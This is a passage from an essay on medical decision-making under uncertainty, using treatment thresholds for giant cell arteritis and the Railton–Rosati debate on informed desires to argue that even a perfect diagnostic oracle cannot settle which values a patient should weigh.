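Even a perfect estimate doesn't determine what a patient should do, because patients who agree on the facts can weigh the outcomes differently. Suppose the oracle gives two women the same 35% chance of giant cell arteritis and the same risk of every side effect. One is a painter who fears blindness most. For her the side effects amount to 2 units of harm and the untreated disease to 10, so the threshold is 20% and she should take the steroids. The other looks after a husband with dementia, and dreads months of broken sleep and changing moods three times as much as the painter does. For her H is 6 and B is 10 − 6 = 4, so the threshold is 60% and she has good reason to refuse the drug, at least until the biopsy.

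If an oracle recommended steroids to both, its recommendation would be based on somebody else's values. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this worry in 2019 about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments for doctors. A ranking that prioritizes survival suits patients who want to live as long as possible, but others would give up some months of life to stay able to work or travel.

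Perhaps a sufficiently knowledgeable oracle could work out the values as well. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that what is good for a person is, roughly, what she would want for her actual self if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids would be good for him. If Railton is right, what is good for a patient is a fact about what her informed self would want for her, and an oracle might discover it like any other fact.

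Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that there may be no such informed self. To be vividly informed about life without sight, the painter would have to know how it feels to the person she would become after years of it. She would also have to know how it feels to keep painting while the steroids damage her bones. These lives would give her different characters and concerns, and one person may be unable to hold them all in mind without one outlook biasing her view of the others. If experiencing so many lives changed her deeply, it is unclear why the woman in the hospital should accept the informed self's advice.

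This problem arises in practice, because people who have lived with a disability for years often rate their lives more highly than others expect. Suppose the painter, having adapted to blindness, would think it half as bad as she does now. Untreated disease would then count as 5 units of harm instead of 10, B would be 3, and the threshold would rise to 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. With a 35% chance of disease, she should take the drug by her present values and refuse it by her later ones. Even with more information about her future, the doctor wouldn't know which set of values to use.

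Railton's idea still works for small corrections. Lonnie doesn't need to live a thousand lives to take advice about dehydration. Similarly, an oracle could tell the painter that many people who lose their sight cope better than they had feared, and she could decide whether that changes her mind. Rosati's objection applies to the stronger claim that complete information would settle the matter for her.

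The oracle could also state its advice as a condition and let the patient weigh the harms. In this example, the threshold is the harm of the side effects divided by the harm of leaving the disease untreated. A woman whose chance of disease is between 25% and 45% should start a full course of steroids if she thinks the side effects are less than 25% as bad as the untreated disease, and refuse it if she thinks they are more than 45% as bad. If her answer is in between, she has a good reason to wait for the biopsy, or to take the drug only until the result comes back.
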